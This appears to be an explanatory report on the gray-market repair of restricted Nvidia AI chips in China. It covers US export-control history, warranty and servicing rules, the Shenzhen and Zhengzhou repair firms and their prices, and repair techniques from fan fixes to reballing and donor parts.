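# Gray-market repair of smuggled Nvidia AI chips in China

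## Which Nvidia chips in China lie outside Nvidia's service

Nvidia, an American company, makes the processors that train and run most of the world's large AI models. US export controls bar it from selling its most powerful products freely in China and from repairing them there. Independent workshops repair them instead, without Nvidia's authorisation, parts or documentation. Most of the workshops reporters have found are in Shenzhen, the electronics hub next to Hong Kong. Two repair companies told Reuters that around a dozen firms offered the service by July 2025 (*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, published by BNN Bloomberg).

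Those two firms said that they mostly fix Nvidia's H100 chip. The US government banned its sale to China in August 2022, before Nvidia had launched it, so the H100s they repair were almost certainly smuggled. But the firms also fix the A100, an older model that Nvidia had on the market for more than two years before the ban. A chip under repair in Shenzhen may therefore have been smuggled or imported legally, and anyone using the repair trade to study smuggling has to distinguish between the two.

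### The parts of an AI chip

"AI chip" here means a data-centre processor used to train or run AI models, along with its memory and board. Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), developed from the processors in gaming cards.

The processor at the centre is a piece of silicon about the size of a large postage stamp (the newer B200 has two). It sits beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are thin slices of memory piled on top of one another. The processor and stacks share a silicon base that carries thousands of very fine connections between them, and the manufacturer joins everything into a single package. This is the main physical difference from a gaming card, where the memory chips are soldered to the circuit board as separate parts and a technician with the right heating equipment can replace one. HBM is hard to replace because it has no solder joints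 on the board to undo.

Solder balls fix the package to a circuit board, which also carries the components that convert the server's power supply to the low voltage and very high current the processor needs. The board is either a PCIe card, which plugs into a standard slot and works in many ordinary servers, or a module, which Nvidia calls SXM. The module bolts flat onto a large baseboard, usually alongside seven others, and switch chips on the baseboard connect all eight at high speed. Chinese traders tend to quote prices per eight-chip server. A repairer can test a card on its own fairly easily, but testing a module requires a matching baseboard with its power supply and cooling.

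### From the 2022 ban to the H200 licences

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, with immediate effect, to send the A100 or the H100 to China. Nvidia disclosed this in a regulatory filing five days later. In October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, put the restriction into a general rule. Since then BIS has by default refused licences for the most powerful chips, though it can make exceptions. Later accounts date the A100 ban differently, to September in the Reuters report and to October in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a 2026 brief by a Washington research group that traces illicit trade.

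The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections without changing the AI arithmetic, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and the H800. For repair purposes, an A800 is nearly the same as an A100. In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about connections, which brought both models under the ban. A month later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company was working on new chips that would not trigger the restrictions (Fortune, 2023).

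The main one was the H20, which has far less computing power but fast memory. Nvidia sold it in China without a licence until April 2025, when the Trump administration began to require one, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Washington let sales resume under licence that summer, but few sales followed. Nvidia's filing of November 2025, as summarised by Game Industry Library (2025), reports about $50 million in licensed H20 revenue and a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments that had lost their buyers because of the licence requirement. According to TrendForce, Kress said that large orders never materialised and pointed to geopolitical tension and Chinese competition. So until 2026 very few chips in China had arrived under a US licence.

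On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). License applications for chips below two ceilings now get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial.

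One limit is 21,000 for "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total is about 15,800. The other limit is 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory speed. The H200 reaches 4,800, while the B200 reaches about 8,000, which is enough to disqualify it. The B200 and its successor, the B300, remain barred.

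An exporter must also meet several conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received, an independent American laboratory must test at least a sample of each shipment, and the buyer must show how it will keep unauthorised users out. The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to end users in China and Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to chips sent from a third country or transferred between companies inside China, so an approved buyer cannot freely resell its H200s to another Chinese company.

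By May 2026 Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then held up sales because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American chips and requires its own approval for every purchase. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that in mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far. The first sizeable deliveries followed within weeks. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the two companies each received roughly 10,000 H200s. Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of their allowance of up to 100,000 chips each outside mainland China.

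By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each, and some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story. On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) to China and that its forecast included none. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The position was the same at the start of December 2026.

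Kress also said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter to 25 October. Assuming an H200 costs $25,000 to $30,000, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips. The "several" companies with 10,000 each may have fewer than that in total, and some of the chips Nvidia counts as sold could be in Hong Kong. The licensed H200s running on the mainland probably number in the tens of thousands, and they are only a few months old.

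### Bought before a ban, smuggled, or licensed

Restricted Nvidia chip models have reached China in three ways. Chinese customers bought some chips lawfully before a ban took effect, others were smuggled into China in breach of US export controls, and the rest came under a licence. The model often shows how a chip arrived, but not always.

| Model | Lawful sale in China | How a unit now in China probably got there |
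| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 2020 to August 2022 | Bought before the ban, or smuggled since |
| A800, H800 | From late 2022 (A800) and 2023 (H800) to October 2023 | Bought before the ban |
| H100 | Never on general sale | Smuggled |
| H20 | Without a licence until April 2025, then only with one | Bought lawfully, mostly before April 2025 |
| H200 | Only with a licence, from mid-2026 to November 2026 | Smuggled or licensed |
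| B200, B300 | Never | Smuggled |

Nvidia cannot legally provide repairs or replacements for restricted products in China, as BNN Bloomberg notes. This applies however the owner acquired the product, so a chip repaired outside Nvidia was not necessarily smuggled. A university that bought a server of A100s from an authorised distributor in 2021 broke no US or Chinese law, but if one of those A100s fails today, the university has to turn to the same workshops as the owner of a smuggled H100. The same is true of a cloud company that bought H800s in the summer of 2023.

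The owner of a licensed H200 is, at least in principle, better placed to get service from Nvidia. Nvidia and BIS know who bought the chip and where it was meant to go, so the owner has no reason to hide it. But if the owner resells it without permission, the new holder is no better placed than someone with a smuggled chip, even though the H200 entered China legally.

Reuters took the repair trade's rapid growth since late 2024 as support for the view that smuggling is substantial. Repairs of H100s are good evidence for that, since hardly any H100s could have entered China lawfully. Repairs of A100s are much weaker evidence. Some A100s have run around the clock for years and now fail more often, and those that arrived before the ban would need repairs even if none had been smuggled.

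Purchase records have the same weakness. C4ADS reviewed Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed AI chips, worth about $1.7 million. In one contract, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor when C4ADS checked in June 2026. The chip model and the seller's identity are not enough to tell whether those A100s had left a US ally's warehouse the month before or had been in a Beijing server room since 2021 and were resold.

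### How smuggled chips arrive

A smuggled chip is usually sold lawfully at first. A company in a third country, often in Southeast Asia, orders servers and names itself as the user, and the server maker ships them there. The chips are then diverted, meaning they leave their authorised buyer or destination and start towards a prohibited one. The buyer, or someone behind it, passes the servers to intermediaries, who move them to mainland China, where resellers with no tie to Nvidia find the final customer. US prosecutors have described such routes in several criminal cases, but estimates of how many chips have been smuggled this way vary widely. In the contracts that C4ADS examined, the restricted chips were often part of large orders covering many products and vendors, which makes a single purchase hard for US regulators to spot.

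Buying, selling and repairing these chips is not illegal in China, and prices suggest that demand has outgrown supply. In July 2025 traders asked more than 3 million yuan (about $420,000) for a server with eight B200s. The B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A person familiar with the market told Reuters, for the AsiaOne story on the Hong Kong stockpile, that by the end of October 2026 Blackwell servers were on offer at more than 20 million yuan and an eight-chip H200 server at more than 6 million, about three times its price a year earlier. The two Blackwell prices may be for different models, so the increase is only a rough guide, but it still gives owners a strong reason to repair a broken chip.

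Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips from the Hong Kong stockpile had gone to the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. If some of those were licensed H200s that entered without Beijing's import approval, importing them broke a Chinese rule but possibly no American one, and they would not count as smuggled in the sense used here.

### Undeclared stock

Researchers who study international agreements on AI have proposed that states declare their AI chips so that inspectors could check the declarations. No treaty in force requires this. The proposals raise the question of undeclared stock, meaning chips that are in a country but missing from the records given to whoever checks an agreement or a licence. For now, BIS does most of this checking, using records that exporters and licence applicants submit.

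Smuggled chips and undeclared stock overlap but are not the same. Nvidia's records may place a smuggled H100 in Malaysia while the Chinese government knows where it is and could declare it. The four A100s show how easily this might happen, because the institute that bought them belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and C4ADS found the purchase in Chinese government documents. Conversely, an A100 that entered China legally in 2021 and has since passed through two resellers and a repair shop might not be on anyone's current list.

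## Why Nvidia cannot repair or replace them

Outside China, owners of defective Nvidia AI chips usually get new ones. The warranty normally lasts three years, according to people who spoke to Reuters for the BNN Bloomberg story. Holders of smuggled chips in China have no such cover, because warranties generally protect only the first buyer and US law forbids Nvidia to service a chip it knows was exported illegally. Owners who bought their chips lawfully are in a better legal position, but most of their warranties have expired.

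### How a warranty return works

The owner of a faulty chip normally deals with the company that built the server. Under Nvidia's *GPU Expert Support Terms and Conditions* (2025), which govern a paid support contract, Nvidia's engineers help find the fault, but if it is in the chip, the customer must ask the server maker for a replacement. For its own DGX servers, Nvidia handles returns itself. In both of these official repair channels, the manufacturer identifies the faulty unit by its serial number.

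A return starts with an error message from the driver, the software through which the server controls the chip. Each type of error has a number; 79, for example, means that the server has lost contact with the chip. Nvidia's *GPU Node Triage* lists the common errors and recommends a response to each. A reset or restart is enough for many of them, but for error 79 the operator takes the server out of use, runs a script that collects its logs, and sends them to the server maker with a description of the problem.

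The owner usually also has to run the "field diagnostic", Nvidia's most thorough hardware test. Nvidia's 2023 guide *RMA Process* (short for return materials authorisation) says the test checks the chip's arithmetic, data transfers and memory. If the chip passes, the owner has to show that the fault is in the board, for instance by moving the board to another server and reproducing the fault there. Nvidia refuses returns for faults that appear only when the memory's error correction is off.

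Next, the manufacturer checks who is requesting the return. Supermicro, an American server maker, asks for the invoice date and number, the model, the serial number and the reason for the return. For customers with a support contract, Nvidia keeps a record linking the customer's account to the product. One of its engineers must confirm both the contract and the need for a return before the process continues.

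Once Supermicro approves a return, the faulty product must arrive within 30 days, with the return number printed on the box. For GPU servers in their first year, Supermicro may send the replacement in advance, and it charges the customer for the new unit if the old one doesn't arrive in time. Nvidia has a similar service for its support customers, who get ten days to send back the faulty equipment. Nvidia pays for shipping both ways if the customer uses an approved carrier and the goods are cleared for export.

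### Who can make a claim

Supermicro's standard warranty applies only to the original purchaser. It also excludes components from other companies, so cover for the Nvidia modules in a Supermicro server presumably comes from special terms on the invoice or from Nvidia. The *General Warranty* of MiTAC, another server maker, runs for three years from the day MiTAC ships the product to its authorised distributor, so a server that spends six months with intermediaries reaches the buyer with six months less cover. If the invoice is missing, MiTAC can work out the shipping date from the serial number.

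Nvidia's support contract ends when the product changes owners. Until then, the customer must register the installation address and tell Nvidia about any move. Dell, by contrast, lets a PC's warranty pass to a second owner, but it asks for the previous owner's details, which someone with a smuggled chip may not have and would probably not want to give.

Suppose a Malaysian company bought an H100 and passed it to intermediaries, who sold it to a customer in China. If the chip fails, the customer can collect the logs, but the warranty claim would fail on the serial number because the invoice is in the Malaysian company's name and Nvidia's records put the chip in Malaysia. The Malaysian company could make the claim if it still exists, but someone would have to get the faulty chip out of China and smuggle the replacement in. It is unclear whether anyone does this. Terms like Supermicro's void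 the warranty once anyone else has repaired the product, so a customer who goes to a workshop first would lose this option too.

A Chinese university that bought a server of A100s in 2021 did so legally, but a three-year warranty on it would have expired by now. Nvidia needed a licence from August 2022, but the general rule gave server makers a little longer. In the briefing *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022), then in charge of export administration at BIS, confirmed that 21 October 2022 was the last day to ship such servers to China without a licence. A three-year warranty on the last of them ended around October 2025, and warranties on the last A800s and H800s ran out about a year later. Some owners may have paid for longer cover. The H20 is the main exception, since one bought in early 2025 should be under warranty until early 2028.

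### The US ban on servicing smuggled chips

The tenth general prohibition in the Export Administration Regulations, as published by BIS, forbids anyone to sell, store, use, transport or "otherwise service" a controlled item knowing that someone has broken the regulations in connection with it. No licence exception overrides this prohibition. Sending an H100 to China without a licence is such a violation, so Nvidia cannot knowingly repair that chip even if the owner sends it to Taiwan or California.

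The ban depends on what Nvidia knows, so repairing a smuggled chip in good faith would not breach it. But good faith is difficult to maintain during a return, because an H100 in Shenzhen is suspicious on its own, and whoever looks up the serial number can learn who first bought the chip and where it should be.

Remote advice is probably prohibited too. General Prohibition Ten does not define servicing, but BIS's rules on replacement parts define it as inspection, testing, calibration or repair. If that definition applies here, an Nvidia engineer who studied the diagnostic log of a chip known to be smuggled would arguably be servicing it.

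BIS has tolerated servicing in one related situation. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even when the data centre is in another country. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* that some data centres may already have received chips without that licence. BIS therefore added that "bona fide operators" need not stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice". Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), points out that BIS did not define the term. The assurance covers only operators whose activities otherwise comply with the regulations, so it is little help to anyone who knowingly bought from a smuggler.

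### Replacement parts for lawfully bought chips

An A100 that reached China lawfully in 2021 and has stayed within the rules since involves no violation, so General Prohibition Ten does not apply. Nvidia still needs permission to send controlled hardware to China. It can apply for a licence or use a licence exception, which lets it ship without applying if it meets set conditions. *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), leaves very few exceptions open for AI chips going to China. One of them, set out in the eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, is for repairs.

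RPL lets an exporter send a part to China to repair equipment that was lawfully exported there. The exporter must replace like with like, may not stockpile spares in China, and must ensure that the old part is returned or destroyed. An A100 server shipped before the ban meets the main condition, lawful export. The definition of a part includes a circuit board with components mounted on it, which fairly describes an SXM module, so Nvidia could plausibly replace a complete A100 module as a part of the server. BIS might object that the server's eight modules, which provide most of its value, are a major subsystem, since the definition excludes "major subsystems".

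The owner could also send the chip abroad for repair. The plainest reading of RPL allows the repairer to then return it to China. BIS allows such returns to a group of other countries only if the exporter, end user and end use are the same as on the original licence, but this restriction does not apply to China.

Replacing a complete unit is harder than replacing a part. The original must have been exported "under a license or authorization granted by BIS", but an A100 sold in 2021 or an A800 sold in early 2023 needed no licence. RPL also rules out replacing equipment that is "worn out from normal use", which may well describe a chip that has run day and night for five years.

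So RPL could cover an A100 or A800 sold before its ban, at least for parts and for repair abroad. Reuters states that Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, which is right about smuggled chips but looks too broad for chips sold before the ban. BIS may read the exception more narrowly, however. According to BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, licence exceptions generally override only the first three prohibitions. The fifth, on prohibited end users and end uses, still applies and would exclude many military buyers.

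Few owners are likely to benefit from RPL, because it permits repairs but does not require them, and Nvidia has no obligation to customers whose warranties have expired.

A licensed H200 fits the exception much better, and its owner may in principle receive official service. The chip was exported under a BIS licence and is only months old, so it should still be under warranty. Nvidia or the server maker could replace a defective one, as long as the customer pays only for transport and labour and the old chip is accounted for. The main doubt is whether the licence allows this, because BIS can add a condition that any replacement parts need a new licence.

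In that case Nvidia would have to apply under the January 2026 policy. BIS would probably refuse a replacement shipped from a warehouse in Taiwan, since the relaxation covers only chips shipped from the United States. A replacement shipped from California would first have to be tested by an independent laboratory, which is a lot of work for a single chip. It is also unclear whether Nvidia's decision in November to stop shipping licensed chips extends to replacements.

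Nvidia cannot avoid these restrictions by working through Hong Kong. BIS confirmed in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule*, updated in January 2023, that the restrictions on China apply there too.

### Repair under Chinese law

Reuters reported that repairing these chips is not illegal in China, though it cited no statute. One of the two Shenzhen firms it interviewed shows its premises in social media advertising, which suggests the firm has little fear of prosecution. Still, the people Reuters spoke to were reluctant to attract attention from the Chinese or US government, and none agreed to be named.

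US officials claim authority over the same work. BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported*, a provision about Libya, restates General Prohibition Ten as binding on everyone, "including a non-U.S. Third Party". A technician in Shenzhen who repairs an H100 knowing that it was smuggled therefore breaks US regulations but no Chinese law. BIS's matching list of violations includes even negotiating such a repair. The same technician could fix the university's A100 without breaking either country's rules.

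The United States cannot easily punish someone in Shenzhen, but it can issue a denial order, which restricts other companies' dealings with the firm it names. An authorised Nvidia partner or a multinational service company has far more to lose from such an order than a small workshop does, which probably helps explain why small workshops do the repairs.

### Nvidia's "nonstarter" claim

In July 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that only the company and its authorised partners could provide the support customers need. The spokesperson said that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and technical support "is a nonstarter, both technically ...". Members of Congress were then proposing compulsory chip tracking because of smuggling, so Nvidia had a reason to play down how useful smuggled chips could be.

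The technical half of this claim is wrong as a description of what happens in China, since some H100s and A100s had been running there for years by then. But owners do lose Nvidia's warranty and support, and the biggest loss is the replacement unit. Instead of filing some paperwork and waiting for a replacement, the owner of a dead chip pays for a repair that may not work or buys another chip at Chinese market prices. Owners also lose the lawful supply of new parts from Nvidia, which matters most for the processor and its HBM. And they lose access to Nvidia's engineers, who under the support contract aim to respond to the most serious problems within an hour at any time of day.

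Operators can get much of the rest without Nvidia's help. The script that collects the logs comes with the Linux driver, which any working server already has. Nvidia's published guides explain what the common errors mean and describe a separate diagnostic program whose longest test takes about half an hour. A competent operator can use these to tell a bad cable or a software bug from a broken chip. For broken chips, the independent firms offer to repair fans, circuit boards and memory faults. The field diagnostic is officially obtained through the server maker, so workshops need an unofficial copy or their own tests.

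The economic half of the claim is more plausible for some owners than for others. A laboratory with a single server can wait while a workshop tries to fix it, but a company training a model on thousands of chips needs spares to keep one failure from holding up the rest, and without a warranty it must buy them all. That makes a large cluster more expensive to run in China than elsewhere. Still, about a dozen repair firms have found customers, so at least some owners find repair worth paying for.

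## What the repair firms do and what they charge

Most public information about the size and prices of this trade comes from two Shenzhen firms that spoke anonymously to Reuters in July 2025. The repairs are easier to study because several technicians film their work, though nearly always on gaming cards. AI chips and gaming cards share many kinds of component, and a technician who can replace one of these on a gaming card can probably replace it on an H100. The big exception is the package that holds the processor and its HBM. This package accounts for most of an AI chip's value.

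### Two firms in Shenzhen

The owners of the larger firm had repaired Nvidia gaming cards for 15 years before they took on AI chips in late 2024 and then set up a separate company for the new work. By July 2025 it was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month, a co-owner told Reuters. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, depending on how complex the fault was. At 500 chips a month, that would bring in 5 to 10 million yuan.

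The second firm rented out GPUs until 2025, when it switched to repairing them. It said it could handle up to 200 AI chips a month, and it charged about 10 per cent of a chip's original selling price. The two firms probably charge similar amounts, since 10 per cent comes to 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for a chip that first sold for $14,000 to $28,000. But the second firm charges more to repair an H100 than an A100, even when the work is the same. An eight-chip H200 server has roughly tripled in price in China over the past year, so repair firms could probably charge more now than they did in July 2025.

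Both firms' repair figures are maximums. The larger firm was advertising for customers on social media, so it had a reason to quote a high number. Its advertisements show a room with space for 256 servers, where it tests chips and confirms repairs under conditions like those in customers' data centres. That is more space than the repairs seem to need, because H100 modules usually run eight to a server and 63 servers could hold a whole month's repairs at once. The firm may use some of the room for other business or may not have filled it.

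The firms offer software testing, fan repair, diagnosis and repair of circuit board and memory faults, and replacement of broken parts. Reuters gives no success rates for these services, and it is unclear whether customers pay when a repair fails.

Three later articles rest on the same Reuters interviews but make the evidence look broader than it is. Notebookcheck's *Gray-market repairs for banned Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs surge in China* merged the two firms' prices into one and added HBM replacement to the list of services, a much stronger claim than Reuters made. The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100* changed "around a dozen" firms to at least a dozen, all in Shenzhen. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* applied the larger firm's figure of 500 chips a month to the other firms, although the only other firm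 with a known capacity could handle 200.

### H200s, Blackwell chips and a workshop in Zhengzhou

The two Shenzhen firms said that they repaired "a range of other chips" besides the H100 and A100, but Reuters did not list them. Ensei, a company registered in Hong Kong that does its repairs in Japan, explicitly offers to repair H200s. Its undated advertisement, *Datacenter GPU Repair*, quotes $2,000 to $8,000 for repairing an H100 or H200. Connector repairs cost the least and memory repairs the most. The cheapest repairs therefore cost about the same as in Shenzhen, and the most expensive cost nearly three times as much. Ensei charges $350 if it cannot fix the chip, says most jobs take one to two weeks, and guarantees its repairs for 90 days.

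Ensei accepts chips from anywhere and offers to send engineers to customers' data centres worldwide. Ensei's advertisement says it gets parts through Chinese suppliers but does not mention smuggled chips or customers in China. The advertisement is weak evidence about repairs in China, and it shows only what the firm says it can do. Ensei turns away B200s because they "are still under NVIDIA warranty", although the owner of a smuggled B200 has no warranty to use.

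*THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (August 2025), a documentary by the American hardware-review channel GamersNexus, gives the best independent look inside a Chinese repair workshop. Its crew spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan, talking to traders, users and repairers. The workshop they filmed is in Zhengzhou, about six hours from Shenzhen by high-speed train, so the skills are not confined to Shenzhen. Its owner, who seems to be the technician known online as Brother Zhang, has a following on the video site Bilibili, and customers all over China send him cards.

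According to the documentary, Chinese repairers salvage valuable components from the dead boards of banned GPUs. These may include gaming cards, since the US controls also cover two of them, the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090. The Zhengzhou workshop took apart a 4090 on camera. Staff told GamersNexus that only a few 5090s had come in for repair, because not many were in use yet. The 5090 belongs to the same Blackwell generation as the B200, but its design is much closer to the 4090's.

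### Finding the fault

A repair starts with the chip still in its server, using the same resets, error messages and diagnostic programs as a warranty return. If the fault persists, someone has to take the chip out. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem SR780a V3 GPU 水迴路維修手冊*, a service manual for a water-cooled H100 and H200 server, calls for two people and a hoist that can lift 181 kilograms. Replacing the server's GPU baseboard takes ordinary screwdrivers, alcohol wipes and fresh heat-conducting material. An official technician can fit a new assembly, but an independent workshop without spares has to find and fix the broken component.

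Technicians usually start by measuring the resistance between ground and each of the board's power rails, which are supply lines at different voltages. An abnormally low reading points to a short circuit, either in a small component or in the processor itself. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5060 Ti survives car crash after being bent in half* describes Brother Zhang doing this with a gaming card. The readings were normal, so he concluded that the processor and memory were not dead. The card started but crashed whenever he installed the driver. The cause was a single memory chip, and resoldering it restored the card's full performance.

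This check is harder on an AI chip. A processor that draws hundreds of amps has very low resistance even when undamaged, so the technician needs a reading from a working board of the same model to compare against. Circuit diagrams also help. The Zhengzhou workshop has them for many gaming cards, but it told GamersNexus that diagrams for the newest models take a while to obtain, and it cannot repair Intel's cards because it lacks the information and experience. Diagrams for an H100 module are probably harder to find than those for a popular gaming card.

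Memory tests can narrow the search further. In Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 5090 with a cracked PCB gets urgent surgery*, the card had power but would not start. The technician, who posts his repairs on YouTube as northwestrepair, first suspected the power supply. A diagnostic program then showed an error in one memory chip during "training", the start-up routine in which the processor adjusts its connection to the memory. He removed the chip and put it back with new solder, and the card started. A test on an H100 can also show which part of the memory is failing, but a technician cannot take that part off the board.

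### Fans, power components, traces and connectors

Fans are the simplest part to repair, and the ones that cool AI chips are part of the server. Neither H100 modules nor Nvidia's H100 cards have their own fans, and the cards rely on the server to blow air through them. A failed fan matters mainly because the chips behind it overheat.

Power components, such as transistor switches, coils and capacitors, are the next easiest to fix. When one fails, the chip may crash occasionally or not start. The technician heats the component until its solder melts, lifts it off and fits another. GamersNexus met a trader in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics district who sells such components to factories and repair shops, so the shops don't depend on Nvidia for them. A workshop that has fixed gaming cards for 15 years will have done this repair thousands of times.

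Damage to the board itself varies more. The board carries signals along thin copper tracks called traces, which run in many layers. If a surface trace breaks, a technician working under a microscope can solder a fine wire across the gap, and northwestrepair ran many such wires across the cracked 5090. Traces inside the board are much harder to reach. Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 4090 gets cooked beyond salvation* describes the same technician's attempt to repair a 4090 with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the normal amount. The technician replaced memory and patched several connections but gave up because of broken traces in the inner layers. The Zhengzhou workshop makes cards of this kind, so some of its products may also be difficult to repair.

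Damage to a cheap connector can disable an expensive chip. 3DTested's *Busted 12VHPWR connector sidelines $30,000 H200 Hopper GPU* reports that northwestrepair fixed an H200 card whose power pins were bent, probably because someone had forced in the cable. The repair has no known link to China, but it shows that an independent technician can save an H200 when the fault is in an ordinary part.

Even a simple fault can be impossible to repair if the part is unavailable. The RTX Pro 6000, an expensive workstation card, has its connector to the computer on a small separate board, which should make it easy to replace. But 3DTested's *$10,000 RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell workstation GPU reportedly snaps* describes a card that lost this connector in transit and became useless because no replacement was available. H100 modules have a similar weakness. The connectors underneath them fit only Nvidia's baseboard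 design, so a workshop may have to take a replacement from another module.

### Removing and resoldering the package

Sometimes the fault is in the solder between the package and the board. A chip heats and cools as its workload changes, and the package and board expand by different amounts. Over the years this can crack some of the solder balls that join them. Technicians fix this by reballing, which means removing the package, cleaning off the old solder, attaching new balls and soldering the package back on.

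GamersNexus filmed the whole process in Zhengzhou. The 4090 in the video was not working when it arrived and had since been through six rounds of repair, which staff had noted on the card. It was working again, but they expected the damaged board to fail eventually, so they decided to move the processor and memory to a new board, made by an outside supplier, that had room for twice as much memory.

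A technician took off the cooler and heated the card to 260°C for about five minutes, until he could lift the processor away. He removed the memory chips with a heater under the board and a jet of air at nearly 400°C. He cleaned off the old solder with copper braid and alcohol. He laid a stencil over the memory chips, eight at a time, poured tiny solder balls into its holes and melted them in place. He used a separate stencil for the processor. He lined up the processor on the new board, heated the board until the solder melted, and let a fan cool it. For the first test, he held a heat sink against the processor and switched on the power.

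He had the card working about two hours after he started. Staff put the success rate at 99 per cent, but someone also said that such cards do not usually start the first time. Both may be true if the workshop counts a card that starts on the second or third attempt as a success. The finished cards sell for a little over 20,000 yuan, about as much as the larger Shenzhen firm charges for its most complex repair of an AI chip. Some customers order 10 or 20 at a time to run AI models.

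The same technique should in principle work on an H100. Its manufacturer also solders the package to the board with heat, so the package can survive that temperature at least once. But an H100 package contains HBM stacks and a silicon base as well as the processor, and each additional joint can crack if the package warps. A mistake also costs far more than on a 4090. Ensei offers to reball H100s and uses X-rays to look for cracked joints. It is reasonable to guess that the Shenzhen firms reball them too, since the larger one has long experience with gaming cards, but Reuters does not mention it.

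### Dead processors and dead HBM

Reballing can't fix a processor that has failed internally. Nobody can repair the silicon, so the workshop has to replace the processor. On a gaming card it can solder on another one as just described, and the Zhengzhou workshop said this is one of its main repairs for cards that have been used for a long time. On an H100 the processor shares its package with the HBM, so the workshop would have to replace the whole package, which Nvidia does not sell to independent repairers.

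A dead HBM stack causes the same problem. The balls under the package are very roughly a millimetre apart, but the thousands of joints under an HBM stack are only about a twentieth of a millimetre apart, with hardened resin filling the gaps. To replace a stack, a technician would have to break through the resin, lift the stack off without disturbing the processor beside it, clean every contact and position a new stack to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. This is work for a chip-packaging factory, and the workshop would also need a spare stack, which memory makers do not sell at retail.

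Ensei nonetheless advertises that it replaces individual HBM stacks on H100s and H200s. It calls the method "BGA rework", which usually means removing and resoldering a package attached by a grid of solder balls. That method can separate the package from the board, but not an HBM stack from the silicon underneath. Ensei may be using the term loosely for a more advanced process. Without a demonstration, there is little reason to believe that it can replace HBM stacks routinely, let alone that workshops in Shenzhen can.

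The memory repairs that Reuters mentions could easily be simpler jobs that involve no physical work on the HBM. A100s and H100s have spare rows of memory cells that can replace failing ones after a reset, so a technician can fix some memory errors with software alone. Other errors come from the components that supply power to the HBM, and these can be replaced because they sit on the board. A cracked solder ball under the package could also cut off the memory's power. In each case, the owner sees a memory fault.

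### Donor parts and scrap

A donor is a broken card or module from which a workshop takes working parts. The Zhengzhou owner keeps every part he can salvage. Mein-MMO's *Technician saves a graphics card that looks like the Hulk* describes a card so badly damaged that Brother Zhang judged only its processor worth saving. He cleaned the processor and soldered it to a working replacement board. The computer did not recognise the card until he made some adjustments, but the card then passed a stress test.

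A workshop could use parts from dead H100 modules to fix faults that it otherwise could not. If one module has a dead processor and another has a ruined board, the workshop could move the working processor package to the working board and return one working H100. This requires a steady supply of dead modules, so a firm that handles hundreds a month has an advantage over one that handles ten. Firmware, the software stored on the board, may be an obstacle. The Zhengzhou workshop said that Nvidia sometimes uses it to block modifications to gaming cards.

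Factories may be another source of donors. Much of Nvidia's hardware is assembled in China, and one factory that did not want to be named told GamersNexus that boards that fail Nvidia's quality checks sometimes stay in the country, where someone salvages the processor and memory and scraps the rest. It is unclear how often this happens or whether it involves AI chips as well as gaming cards.

A chip becomes scrap when its package is beyond repair and the workshop has no replacement package. Ensei refuses boards with severe corrosion or a cracked substrate, the bottom layer of the package, which connects it to the solder balls. A burned-out processor, an HBM stack with more bad rows than spare rows, or overheating during repair would normally also put a package beyond repair. The workshop can keep the power components, connectors and board for later repairs if they still work.

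### What the RTX 5090 conversions show

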